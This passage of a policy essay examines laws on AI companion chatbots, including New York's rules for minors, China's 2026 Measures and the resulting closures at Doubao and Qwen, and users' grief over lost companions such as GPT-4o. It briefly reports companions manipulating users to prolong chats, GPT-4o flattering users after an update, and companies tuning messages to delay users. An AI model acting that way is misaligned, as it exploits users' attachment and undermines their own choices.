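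Brinsa points out that the memory clause restricts the use of information, not its storage. Hochul therefore went further than the text when she announced that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about minors' health. Brinsa also repeats the Future of Privacy Forum's most awkward example, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy, asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts, and may get no warning based on the earlier conversation. The assistant could avoid this problem by telling every child who asks about the bar that it contains peanuts.

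Repeated distress is a harder problem. All 12 state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation when the signs are repeated or severe. New York's memory clause has no exception for safety so, read literally, it could prevent an assistant from recognising that a worrying message is Ben's third that week. The attorney general or the legislature should clarify that companies may use earlier messages to protect a user.

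### Other ways to protect minors

Most U.S. states with companion laws regulate a company's precautions rather than individual replies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* identifies California's SB 243, from 2025, as the first companion law with protections tailored to minors. According to Tobey and colleagues, most of the state laws require "reasonable measures", usually when a company knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor. These measures generally include limiting manipulation, blocking sexual content and giving parents tools to manage privacy settings and screen time.

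Under this approach, a company doesn't automatically break the law when its assistant writes one prohibited sentence. If Ben's assistant calls itself his friend, the company can defend itself by showing how it trained and tested the assistant and filtered its output. This is fairer to careful companies, because nobody can predict everything a language model will write. But it also makes violations harder to prove, and companies will argue that almost any precaution was reasonable.

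California's new law, SB 1119, is meant to make precautions easier to check. Companies must assess the risks to children, show how they have tried to eliminate them and submit to an independent audit, Levy reports. An auditor can find a dangerous pattern across millions of conversations, which a regulator who waits for complaints might miss. The advantage of New York's list is that a parent can often tell from a screenshot whether a reply breaks the law.

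Colorado and Georgia also require companies to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages. In Georgia, the duty applies only if it is proportionate to the risk that minors will reach sexually explicit features. A homework assistant without such features could therefore avoid age checks in Georgia, but in New York it would need them unless it met one of the state's exemptions.

Connecticut's stricter law depends on whether a companion is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services, with limited exceptions. This test covers a product before it has harmed anyone. But a determined user can get many language models to produce almost anything. If "capable" includes replies that only elaborate tricks can produce, few companies could offer minors a companion without legal risk. If it means replies that ordinary teenagers are likely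 to encounter, the test is much closer to a "reasonable measures" standard.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and the ban took full effect on 25 November. In the weeks before, it limited minors to two hours of chat a day, with further reductions to follow. Minors could still make videos and stories with characters. The company also began estimating users' ages with its own system and an outside verification service. The ban removes the risk of minors chatting with an affectionate or possessive character, but it also removes harmless conversations. It suits an entertainment app better than a general-purpose assistant, where the same rule would leave a student without help in chemistry.

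Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to fine Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and had no effective age checks, although the company claimed to exclude minors. Regulators can apply privacy law without waiting for a statute on companions. But it doesn't limit how affectionate a company can make its characters, as long as the company checks ages and handles data lawfully.

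Australia regulates chatbot content through industry codes that took effect in March 2026. The codes require companies to keep minors from sexually explicit chatbot conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, using age assurance where the risk warrants it. Breaches can lead to penalties of up to A$49.5 million. These limits address the most dangerous replies and avoid arguments over flattery, but they don't prevent a companion from telling a lonely 15-year-old that it loves her. China, by contrast, bans virtual partners for minors.

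### Bills in Congress

The US House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the package would require online platforms to adopt "reasonable policies" against certain harms to children and would introduce parental controls for AI chatbots. It would allow stricter state laws, so New York could keep its list.

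A rival Senate bill would impose a broader "duty of care" on social media platforms, requiring them to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. In April, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would let parents set time limits and switch off rewards and notifications. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is much stricter and would ban AI companions for minors. Senate bills on the subject cleared committee in August, but at the end of October Levy still said Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

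### Vague words and cautious companies

Critics of New York's law object most to its wording, which doesn't define flattery, sycophancy or emotional appeals. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". One of the organisation's examples is a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The sentence could encourage a frightened child to keep talking to adults as well, but it suggests that the chatbot feels an emotion and might count as flattery.

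The industry group Tech:NYC shares the Business Council's worry about homework tools and coding assistants, according to The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026). Ben's example suggests that the law allows a wide range of tutoring, but a company that could face a $25,000 penalty for one misjudged compliment may prefer to block minors altogether. The Business Council also complained that the bill didn't let companies correct a mistake before facing a penalty, and the final law doesn't either.

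Supporters can reply that the attorney general has the power to issue clarifying rules, and that courts regularly interpret broad words such as "deceptive". A narrower definition would still be better. One California bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, defines "sycophantic" by the main purpose for which a chatbot validates a user's preferences or desires. Such a rule would allow honest praise for a good answer. New York could also restore the condition from its January version, or exempt occasional mistakes by companies that test their products properly.

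### Teenagers with nobody else to talk to

Some teenagers turn to a chatbot because the people around them are causing their distress. A gay boy with hostile parents may value a companion that remembers his story and seems to care about him. Under New York's law, he could still discuss his feelings if he brought them up, but he would have to explain his situation again in every session, and the chatbot couldn't present itself as a friend.

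*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by a technology policy think tank, argues that bans and sweeping restrictions cut children off from useful tools. It prefers parental controls, digital literacy and targeted safeguards for conversations about suicide. Parental controls work well when a family agrees on the rules. They are less suitable for a child who relies mainly on a chatbot for support and has hostile parents, because the parents could switch it off. A legal limit would at least leave that child with the same chatbot as others of the same age.

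Nobody has tested whether such a listener helps isolated teenagers as much as a companion with a persona does. The experiments with adults are somewhat encouraging, because participants found replies compassionate even without a name or a personal history. But those experiments didn't remove memory from an established relationship. New York could reduce the risk by letting minors choose specific facts for a chatbot to remember, such as a health condition or the name of a trusted adult.

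### Age checks and adults' privacy

New York makes the restricted version the default, so adults have to prove their age if they want a companion that expresses feelings and remembers their lives. An adult who refuses can still use the restricted version. But someone who has told nobody about an AI partner may be especially unwilling to upload a passport or a selfie to the company behind it. Deleting the data afterwards protects users only if the company actually does it and nobody steals the data first.

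Mistakes in estimating age are unavoidable. Suppose an app has a million users in New York, 100,000 of them minors, and estimates their ages from selfies. If it mistakes 10% of the minors for adults and 5% of the adults for minors, 10,000 minors get the full version and 45,000 adults get the restricted one unless they prove their age another way. The company could let fewer minors through by requiring users to look at least 25, but more adults would then need a second check.

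Ambrose proposes instead that parents mark a phone or tablet as a child's when they set it up, and that the device signal this to apps and websites. This would shift the burden from adults who want human-like features, where New York puts it, to parents who want protection for their children. Adults wouldn't have to prove their age, and chatbot companies wouldn't have to collect more data. But children would be unprotected if their parents didn't mark the device or if they borrowed someone else's.

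Laws that don't explicitly require age checks can still lead platforms to collect more information about users' ages. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in a post quoted by Roll Call that the KIDS Act could have this effect as platforms try to avoid liability. He expects them to rely on identity documents, facial scans and analysis of users' activity.

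### How well age limits work

A rule in the terms of service is the weakest kind of age limit. Many children have used AI chatbots well before the usual minimum age of 13, so it is reasonable for New York not to accept a user's claim to be an adult.

Stricter age checks have some effect, but they also move users elsewhere. Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, studied American states that had introduced age checks for pornography. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by almost the same percentage. Searches for VPNs, which make a device appear to be somewhere else, rose by about a quarter. Search data can't show how many of these people were minors, but the results suggest that checks on a few well-known companion apps would send some users to obscure ones with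 fewer safeguards.

Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Within weeks, the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that a government can make large companies act, but not how many children opened new accounts or whether those who stayed away were better off.

Teenagers can get around New York's law in similar ways. A VPN can hide a user's location, although the company still has the same legal duty towards anyone physically in the state. Teenagers might also use an older sibling's account, or run an open model on a home computer with no company involved. Character.AI's ban could provide better evidence than pornography or social media laws, because it affected minors who already had companions. No published study appears to have followed these teenagers to find out whether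 they spent more time with friends, switched to other apps or lost support they needed.

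## Rules that reach adults and the harm of losing a companion

New York's list of banned features protects only people under 18. China's rules also cover adults, and when they took effect in July 2026, the country's most popular chatbot apps closed their companion features. The rules were meant to prevent dependence, but they contributed to many adults losing characters they had talked to for years.

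### What China's rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026. Articles 8 and 10 set the broadest limits on fostering dependence. According to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation (2026), Article 8 forbids companies from catering to users so much that it causes emotional dependence or addiction and damages users' real relationships. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests.

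English summaries disagree about whether the first of these bans requires both dependence and damaged relationships, or only one of them. Latham & Watkins and City-Yuwa join the two with "and", while *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, an analysis on the American law and policy site Just Security, uses "or". If "and" is right, a company could defend itself by showing that a dependent user still saw her friends.

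Article 10 bars companies from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. An app that displaced friendships by accident wouldn't break this article, though it might break Article 8. Just Security points out that the United States has no comparable ban for adults.

Most of the other provisions are more concrete:

| Subject | Rule | Who benefits |
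|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | A reminder to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use | All users |
| Signs of dependence | A prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that an AI generates the replies | Users who show such signs |
| Leaving | The service must stop when the user asks, and the company may not keep the conversation going to prevent it | All users |
| Danger to life | The company must intervene and call a guardian or emergency contact | Users in crisis |
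| Intimate roles | No virtual partners or relatives | Minors |
| Other companion services | Only with a parent's or guardian's consent | Children under 14 |
| Chat history | Users may copy and delete it | All users |
| End of a service | Notice in advance or, if that is impossible, a prompt announcement | All users |

Latham & Watkins says the two-hour reminder is for users who seem dependent, but the full text applies it to everyone. The rule on leaving would probably cover "before you go, I want to say one more thing", the most effective reply in the goodbye experiment.

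A company must assess the safety of its service before launching it or adding companion features, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It sends the report to the provincial regulator, and app stores must check that the report exists before listing the app. The assessment covers how long people use the service and how the company handles crises. But it has no separate heading for emotional dependence, as Just Security notes, so companies don't have to directly measure the harm that the Measures are mainly meant to prevent.

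In China, a company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers. New York can demand $25,000 for a single violation. These fines are small for a company the size of ByteDance, but Chinese regulators can also suspend new registrations or order a service to stop.

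The Measures don't treat companionship itself as a harm. Article 6 encourages companies to develop services that keep older people company or support particular groups. Adults may have a virtual partner, although a general ban on pornographic content rules out explicit role-play.

After the December 2025 draft, the regulator narrowed the scope to continuing emotional interaction and exempted services such as work assistants and educational tools. The draft would have barred companies from imitating an older user's relatives, but the final text requires only guidance, risk warnings and prompt help. It also drops the requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user threatens suicide. The rules for minors became stricter. The draft allowed emotional companionship with a guardian's consent, but the final text bans virtual partners and relatives for minors even if their parents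 agree.

### What the companies closed

Tencent acted first, removing custom characters from its assistant, Yuanbao, on 30 June. On 3 July, ByteDance told users of its assistant, Doubao, that it would close the same feature on 15 July. Alibaba's Qwen followed with its own announcement a day later. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Qwen planned to disable human-like and user-made characters on 10 July, and that users would lose the characters' settings and their past conversations. Doubao kept this data available until 15 October.

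Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Qwen had about 166 million. Doubao's users had made more than 8 million characters by May 2024, the date of the last published count, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Users also lost characters that weren't companions. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) notes that people used such characters to practise languages and write scenes.

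ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app, so it apparently doesn't believe the Measures forbid companions for adults. In its notice, it attributed the closure to a "product adjustment". Outside observers have suggested several other reasons.

The vague scope of the rules probably matters most. Companies have to judge what counts as continuing emotional interaction, and Just Security observes that all three responded in roughly the same way, by removing custom characters and leaving the assistant alone. If ByteDance had kept the characters, it might have had to run Doubao, an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, as a companion service, including emergency contacts and a mode for minors. Without them, it can argue that Doubao is an exempt tool for work and questions. Removing the characters does the company little harm, because it keeps the assistant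 and only some of its users lose anything.

User-made characters also make the ban on virtual partners for minors hard to obey. A 15-year-old can quickly write a description of a boyfriend, and the company would have to recognise either that the user is a minor or that the character is a virtual partner. Moving companions to a separate app doesn't solve this problem. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the Measures took effect, still said the app "may" require age verification. Once someone switches on the app's mode for minors, only four characters remain, all for schoolwork.

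The companies may also have wanted an excuse to save money. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese internet commentator who thinks the companies wanted to prevent abuse by third parties and to invest less in a business with poor commercial prospects. This is plausible, since the computing power for long conversations costs money, but neither company has published figures for the feature.

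Some users suspect the rules are meant to raise the birth rate. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that the state bans any app that keeps women from giving birth, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). The Measures don't mention the birth rate, and a government with that aim would be unlikely to leave virtual boyfriends legal for adult women. Still, the suspicion is understandable because the rules treat damage to real relationships as a harm to prevent.

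Smaller companion apps stayed open. If the most attached users move to them, and these apps are slower to comply with the rules, the closures will have sent the people most at risk of dependence to services with fewer safeguards.

Doubao's deadline for deleting the data passed on 15 October, and there appears to be no public count of how many users had saved or rebuilt their characters. News came the same week that Character.AI might close, though no regulator had ordered it to. The company had filed for bankruptcy protection and was looking for a buyer, according to ifanr's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), a Chinese technology column whose title means "When an AI companion company dies". Character.AI still had about 12 million monthly users but was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It expected to complete a sale by early December and warned that it might otherwise shut down. Users would be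 able to export their data, but the company didn't promise that their characters could continue anywhere else.

### Loss as a harm in its own right

Loss here means the harm users suffer when a companion they are attached to disappears or changes beyond recognition against their will. They can suffer it whether or not the companion was good for them, just as someone can be better off after a divorce and still be miserable for a year.

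Users who lose a companion may also lose a nightly source of comfort and a record of two years of their lives. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of the Chinese closures, connects these losses with older research on virtual worlds and online games, whose users also lost routines, archives and communities when a company switched off the servers. Players of those games mostly missed places and other people, while companion users miss something that answered them personally and seemed to know them.

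The loss is often incomplete, which can make it harder to accept. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) borrows the term "ambiguous loss" from grief psychology, where it describes losing someone who is neither fully present nor fully gone. After a company changes the underlying model, a user can still open the app and find the same name and picture, but the replies seem to come from a stranger.

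Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate student, told Sixth Tone that losing her Doubao character felt like a break-up. She had talked to the character, Scaramouche from the video game *Genshin Impact*, for more than five hours a day and credited him with pulling her out of self-doubt. She understood why the company had to follow the rules but felt that the abrupt closure ignored what users had invested.

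Another user, surnamed Chen, had modelled her character on a former boyfriend and uploaded recordings of his voice. She and the character exchanged more than 35,000 messages in about eight months. The chats became an addiction and made her cling to the past, yet she joined a protest group after the closure. She also tried to recreate the character on Maoxiang and paid for another copy on a different platform, but none of the copies felt the same.

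A woman from Tianjin published a memorial to her "AI husband", according to *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026). She knew he was only code but said he had given her more emotional support than anything else. Other users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, so in a sense they were losing the same person twice. Some deleted the apps in protest or urged others to call the authorities. Just Security also mentions that some parents were relieved because their small children had been spending a lot of time with AI companions.

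Reporters who look for grieving users will find some, even if such users are rare. If one in a thousand of the 8 million characters had a grieving owner, that would be 8,000 people, more than enough to fill social media for weeks. The interviews show how painful the loss can be, but not how many users felt it or how long it lasted.

### Replika in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have studied two earlier removals in more detail. In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika. The company made the decision itself, partly in response to an order from Italy's data protection authority. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the moral standing of AI systems, reports that about half of Replika's users had designated it as a romantic partner. On the app's Reddit forum, users described their companions as "lobotomized", and some mentioned thoughts of suicide. Luka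 later let existing users return to the earlier version.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compared Reddit posts and comments from before and after the change. Words associated with mourning and poor mental health became more common, as did anger at the company and requests for refunds. *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites a Harvard Business School working paper in which the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, and describes this as causal evidence. That description is too strong, because *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* acknowledges that its comparison of posts can't establish causation, which is why the researchers added an experiment with an imagined update. Although the share rose fivefold, more than 99% of posts still didn't concern mental health. For a few users, though, the distress was clearly severe.

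OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. On 7 August 2025, it replaced the model with GPT-5 for most users without a transition period. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. On 29 January 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT for good, and on 13 February it carried this out. Three studies have examined what people wrote about these removals:

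| Study | Posts | How many expressed attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts on X, 6–14 August 2025 | About 27% |
| Naito | 150 posts, mostly from X, in the first 48 hours | 78% of Japanese posts, 38% of English ones |
| Wu | 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts on X, August 2025 to March 2026 | About 15% of the posts clear enough to classify |

The percentages differ because the researchers counted different things. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) had two people read every post and looked for any sign of a bond, such as one user's statement, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." In 13% of posts, people said they relied on GPT-4o for their work. Wu counted only posts that gave trust or a continuing relationship as a reason to keep the model. Wu used the language model GPT-4o mini to sort the posts and has so far checked its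 accuracy only for users' reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) sorted the posts alone, with a chatbot as the second judge. Naito attributes the gap between Japanese and English posts to a stronger sense of connection with others in East Asian cultures, but didn't test this. The gap may also exist because different kinds of people use X in Japan and in English-speaking countries.

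All three samples overrepresent vocal users. Lai and Wu collected only posts with a hashtag calling for the model's return, which excluded anyone who moved to GPT-5 without complaint. The accounts in Wu's sample published almost ten posts each on average. These figures can't show what share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users were attached to GPT-4o.

The studies are more useful for showing what protesters objected to. In Lai's sample, 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice also demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of the other posts. Expressions of grief were about equally common in both groups. More than half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" made such demands, though that number is too small to prove much. Wu found that among posts with a specific demand, 46% asked for accountability, 42% for the model itself, and only about 1% for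 compensation or similar redress. Many protesters evidently cared about how OpenAI had made the decision as well as what they had lost.

Many also said the newer models lacked empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by sending identical messages to GPT-4o and two later models in 14 emotional scenarios, including grief and a romantic approach to the chatbot. An automated judge scored 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. All three models averaged between 8.7 and 8.9 for empathy. The newest was better at recognising a crisis (9.2 against 8.4 for GPT-4o) but slightly more likely to give risky advice. In a scenario where a minor revealed self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the danger early in the conversation, while the newest model never fell below 7.8.

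The change users noticed may still have been real. The researchers tested small models, not the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and their scripted conversations had no shared history to lose. Users may have missed a familiar way of talking that an empathy score doesn't measure. But the result shows why a company might be right to retire a model that people love.

### Does grief prove dependence or value?

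Supporters of the Chinese closures can read users' grief as proof that they had become dependent. Someone who talks to a character for five hours a day and cries when it disappears looks like the person the Measures were written for. Chen's story fits this reading best, because her companion made it harder to get over a real relationship and she still spent money to replace the companion.

However, grief alone shows attachment, not dependence. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues talked to a chatbot for only a few minutes a day, yet even they became sadder about parting from it. If grief proved dependence, a companion that had helped someone through a terrible year would count as harmful because that person was sorry to lose it.

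Opponents of the closures read the same grief as proof that the companions were valuable. Li's account supports them, since she described a lasting change in how she saw herself. But grief alone doesn't prove that a companion was valuable, because people also suffer when they give up cigarettes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married father who had spent much of his time in an app as a prince with a female knight to protect him. He couldn't stop thinking about it, so he deleted it for the sake of his family, and afterwards felt empty and broken.

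Grief alone is not enough evidence for either reading. Judging whether someone was dependent requires facts about the rest of their life, such as whether they had stopped seeing friends before the closure and what they did after it. The companion was probably getting in the way if the user is sleeping better and meeting people three months later, but it was probably providing real support if they still have nobody to talk to. No published study appears to have followed users for months after a company removed their companion. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues can't fill this gap, because few of its participants had used ChatGPT for company.

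A regulator can count users' distress at losing a companion as a harm in itself. A dependent user may be better off in the end and still suffer badly at first, and some of the users who wrote about Replika were thinking of suicide. A rule that causes companions to disappear should therefore reduce the harm of losing them, whether or not companions are good for users.

### How to soften an ending

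The simplest safeguard is advance notice. Article 20 of the Measures requires it but sets no minimum period. Qwen gave users six days before it disabled their characters, Doubao gave them twelve, and OpenAI gave about two weeks in 2026. When the companion app Soulmate announced in 2023 that it was closing, Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, questioned 58 of its users before and after the closure. According to ifanr, some used the remaining time to explain to their companion what was about to happen, and others wrote a last scene in which the two of them sat on a sofa holding hands until the servers shut down.

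Advance notice evidently doesn't reconcile users to a decision they reject. Wu found that posts peaked around GPT-4o's second removal, even though it came with a warning and half a year after the first. The movement had had months to organise, so the peak doesn't show that people were more upset than in August. A long notice period may also be dangerous if the company is removing a model because it misses signs of self-harm.

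Companies can also let users take their conversations with them. The Measures give users the right to copy their chat history, although that right took effect five days after Qwen's deadline for disabling user-made characters. Doubao's users could save their chats, but ifanr reports that the company suggested using screenshots or shared text, which is slow for two years of messages.

A complete chat log saves only what the companion has already said. Its next reply would depend on the written persona, the underlying model, the software that selects memories and the safety rules, and the company can change any of these without telling the user. A useful export would include at least the persona and the stored memories in a form that other apps can read. This fuller export also raises a privacy problem that a chat log alone may not. Chen's former boyfriend might object to one company having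 recordings of his voice, and more strongly to three companies having them.

According to Sixth Tone, Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to Maoxiang, but the two apps' servers aren't connected. ifanr found no way to move a character together with its memories, so users had to create it again. Those who tried noticed that the voice, reasoning and memory were all different. Whether the re-created character counts as the same companion depends on what the user thinks a companion is. Lai draws on Banks's finding that some Soulmate users saw their companion as an idea they could bring back to life elsewhere, while others believed it had died with the app. To his user, "Rui" existed only in GPT-4o and so couldn't be moved.

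Transferring users also benefits the company, which keeps customers it might have lost. ByteDance moved people from a general assistant, where the companion was one feature among many, to an app built around companions, which is an odd result for rules against dependence. A fairer offer would let users choose a competitor's service or none at all. The Measures already forbid companies from passing conversations to third parties without the user's clear consent, so a transfer between companies would have to be the user's decision.

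Naito recommends keeping both the old and new models available for a short period so that users can get used to the change. This seems sensible for a model update, since users can compare the two and move important conversations gradually. It makes less sense for an app that is closing, and nobody has tested whether the overlap reduces distress.

Some users mainly want to say goodbye. Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, told the Associated Press that she never got the chance. (She may be the same Li who spoke to Sixth Tone.) One of the GPT-4o users Lai quotes also regretted not saying goodbye. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that people recover only when others acknowledge their distress. Chen wants companies to offer users ways to mourn, save memories and move characters.

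Poonsiriwong and colleagues have designed such endings. They collected 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums about relationships with AI and used a language model to find those about an ending. People who had decided to leave showed a greater sense of closure than people whose companion had been taken from them, though this may be partly because people tend to end a relationship when they are ready to. People who thought a change was reversible often got stuck trying to fix the companion, which is a reason for companies to state clearly whether a change is permanent.

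One of their designs is a companion in the form of a cloud, with a limited lifespan that users know from the start. Another helps users practise skills for human relationships before the companion ends. The designs are prototypes, and the paper describes no major companion app with a deliberate ending. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* warns that users who have bonded with a companion might object strongly to a built-in death. They would have some reason to, since a planned ending causes the loss it is supposed to soften. A fixed lifespan is easier to defend for a companion that helps someone through a particular crisis than for one that keeps a housebound person company.

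Suppose the company behind Adam, Lena's companion, decides to close its app. It could tell her 60 days ahead, outside the conversation, that the closure is final. She could download her chats, Adam's description and the notes he draws on, and decide whether to send them to another service. Adam could then mention the closing date if she brings it up, and have a last conversation with her if she wants one. He shouldn't say that he is afraid to die or ask her to save him, because that would exploit her urge to care for him just as she is losing him. The company also shouldn't use the last conversation to sell her a new subscription.

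None of this would be very expensive for ByteDance or OpenAI. But a company that has run out of money may not be able to keep its servers on for another 60 days, and its creditors will care more about its licences than about giving users time to say goodbye. A rule on endings would therefore have to apply while the company still has money, for example by requiring it to offer exports at all times and to set aside enough to pay for an orderly closure.

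## Whether the state may limit what adults choose

China's rules protect adults as well as children from dependence on AI companions, but most American limits on what a companion may say apply only to minors. A legislator who wants to extend those limits to adults has to defend paternalism, which means restricting people's choices for their own good. The philosopher John Stuart Mill rejected paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that the state may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others.

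Some rules for adults aren't paternalistic. A ban on false advertising, for instance, helps people get what they meant to choose. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished "hard" paternalism, which overrides a free and informed choice, from "soft" paternalism, which intervenes only when ignorance, pressure or compulsion has made the choice less than voluntary. Many disagreements about companions depend on whether their users' choices are voluntary in this sense.

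### The argument for leaving adults free

The argument has three premises:

- Adults are the best judges of their own good.
- Companions harm nobody except, perhaps, their users.
- Bans take away real comfort.

FIRE, an American free-speech group, argues in *The case for treating adults as adults* that adulthood includes "the freedom to err". It fears that if adults can sue over distress a chatbot caused them, companies will have to treat every customer as if they were on suicide watch.

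Adults sometimes misjudge how a product will affect them. In the month-long British trial, some participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Agarwal and colleagues quote a Reddit user who felt anxious whenever they were away from their AI boyfriend, but bad while chatting with him because he was fake. That person's continued use is poor evidence that the relationship is good for them.

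Mill could accept such examples, because he argued that people make mistakes about their own lives but officials, who know them only as averages, make more. A rule based on the trial would treat a housebound widower the same as Lena, the student with the nightly companion. Mill's objection is strong against a uniform restriction but weaker against a rule that helps Lena act on her own later judgement, since officials would not have to know what is good for her.

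Companions can also affect other people. A husband may feel betrayed by his wife's AI boyfriend, and if enough people withdrew into such relationships, others would find it harder to get human company. But friends and spouses have no legal right to an adult's free time, and the state doesn't intervene when someone neglects friends or a spouse to train for marathons. A large effect on society would be a better reason to regulate, but the evidence that companions displace human contact is still weak.

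Some philosophers doubt that the comfort is worth protecting. Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that robot pets benefit older people only if the owners deceive themselves about what the robot is. John Danaher defended robot friendship in 2019 by pointing out that people can't inspect a human friend's inner life either and have to judge by behavior. His argument won't persuade anyone who thinks friendship requires real feeling. But companions can relieve loneliness whether or not they count as friends, and many users feel that relief while knowing they are talking to a machine.

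A more practical objection is that the state can often ban a feature without taking away the comfort users get from a companion. A companion that no longer pleads with users to stay at bedtime can still comfort them the next evening. The premise about comfort is therefore a strong argument against banning companions but a weak one against banning particular tactics. Romance is the exception, because someone who wants a lover finds comfort in the companion's professions of love, and banning those would remove that comfort.

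### The argument for limits

Supporters of limits for adults also rely on three premises:

- Human-like features act on social instincts that users can't switch off.
- The product partly creates the preference it satisfies.
- Companies gain when users become dependent.

If all three are true, the fact that people choose a companion says less than usual about whether it is good for them.

The claim about instincts is well supported, since people who know that a chatbot is a program are still polite to it and still become attached. But film music also works on feelings that audiences can't turn off, and that isn't considered a reason to regulate it. A restriction is justified only when the instinct works against a decision the user has made. De Freitas suggests that regulators ask whether a feature supports the user or makes it harder to leave. That test would allow patience and empathy but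 not a show of distress when the user says goodbye.

The claim about preferences revives a dispute between the economists John Kenneth Galbraith and Friedrich Hayek. In 1958, Galbraith argued that satisfying a want is less important if the producer created it. Hayek replied that almost every want beyond food, shelter and sex comes from outside the person, and that nobody would want literature if nobody wrote it. His reply defeats Galbraith's general claim. Several people with AI partners weren't looking for romance until the chatbot proposed it, but people also fall in love with colleagues when they weren't looking for romance.

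A narrower version of the argument still holds, and it depends on whether people would keep the preference if they knew how it arose. Suppose Lena learns that the company tried 40 goodnight messages on its users and kept the one that delayed them longest. The preference is hers if she still wants Adam, her AI companion, to say it. But if she feels tricked, the company has less right to cite her choice in its defence.

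Cafés and companion apps both profit from regular customers, though an app with a flat monthly fee may earn more from people who chat less. Unlike a café, an app can adapt to each customer based on what kept that person using it. The commercial incentive doesn't prove that companions harm anyone, but it is a reason not to rely on a company's own claims about user satisfaction.

### A charity's companion and a bedtime limit

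Suppose a charity takes over Adam. It charges nothing, shows no advertising and doesn't care how long anyone stays. Lena still talks to him until one in the morning and sees less of her friends. If the profit motive were the only reason for limits, the state would have no reason to restrict this version of Adam. Anyone who still wants the state to intervene must show that Lena's choice isn't voluntary or defend hard paternalism.

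The charity could still produce a harmful companion by accident. If it trained Adam on the replies that users rated highly, Adam might start flattering users, as GPT-4o did after an update that OpenAI later withdrew. A duty to test for such effects should therefore apply to charities as well as companies, although rules on sales tactics matter only for organisations with something to sell.

Suppose Lena, calm at noon, limits herself to 30 minutes a day on the app. At 11:40 p.m. she has used up her time and begs for more. Philosophers compare such cases with Odysseus, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. Holding Lena to her limit isn't ordinary paternalism, because she set it herself.

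But Lena isn't always wiser when she is calm. If her grandmother died that afternoon, she didn't know about it at noon. A delay solves most of this problem. Online gambling companies in Britain have to let customers set a deposit limit, and a customer who wants to raise it must wait at least 24 hours. Adam's app could work the same way, and during the wait it could offer Lena an assistant without a persona and the number of a crisis line. It shouldn't let Adam argue for lifting the limit.

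### Gambling, alcohol, novels and pets

Gambling is the closest comparison for the AI companion business, because some customers of both keep paying for something they no longer enjoy. Where gambling is legal, most governments let adults bet and regulate the seller. But gambling companies profit from their customers' losses, which appear on bank statements. An hour with an AI companion can benefit both the user and the company, and there is no similar record of when the user doesn't benefit.

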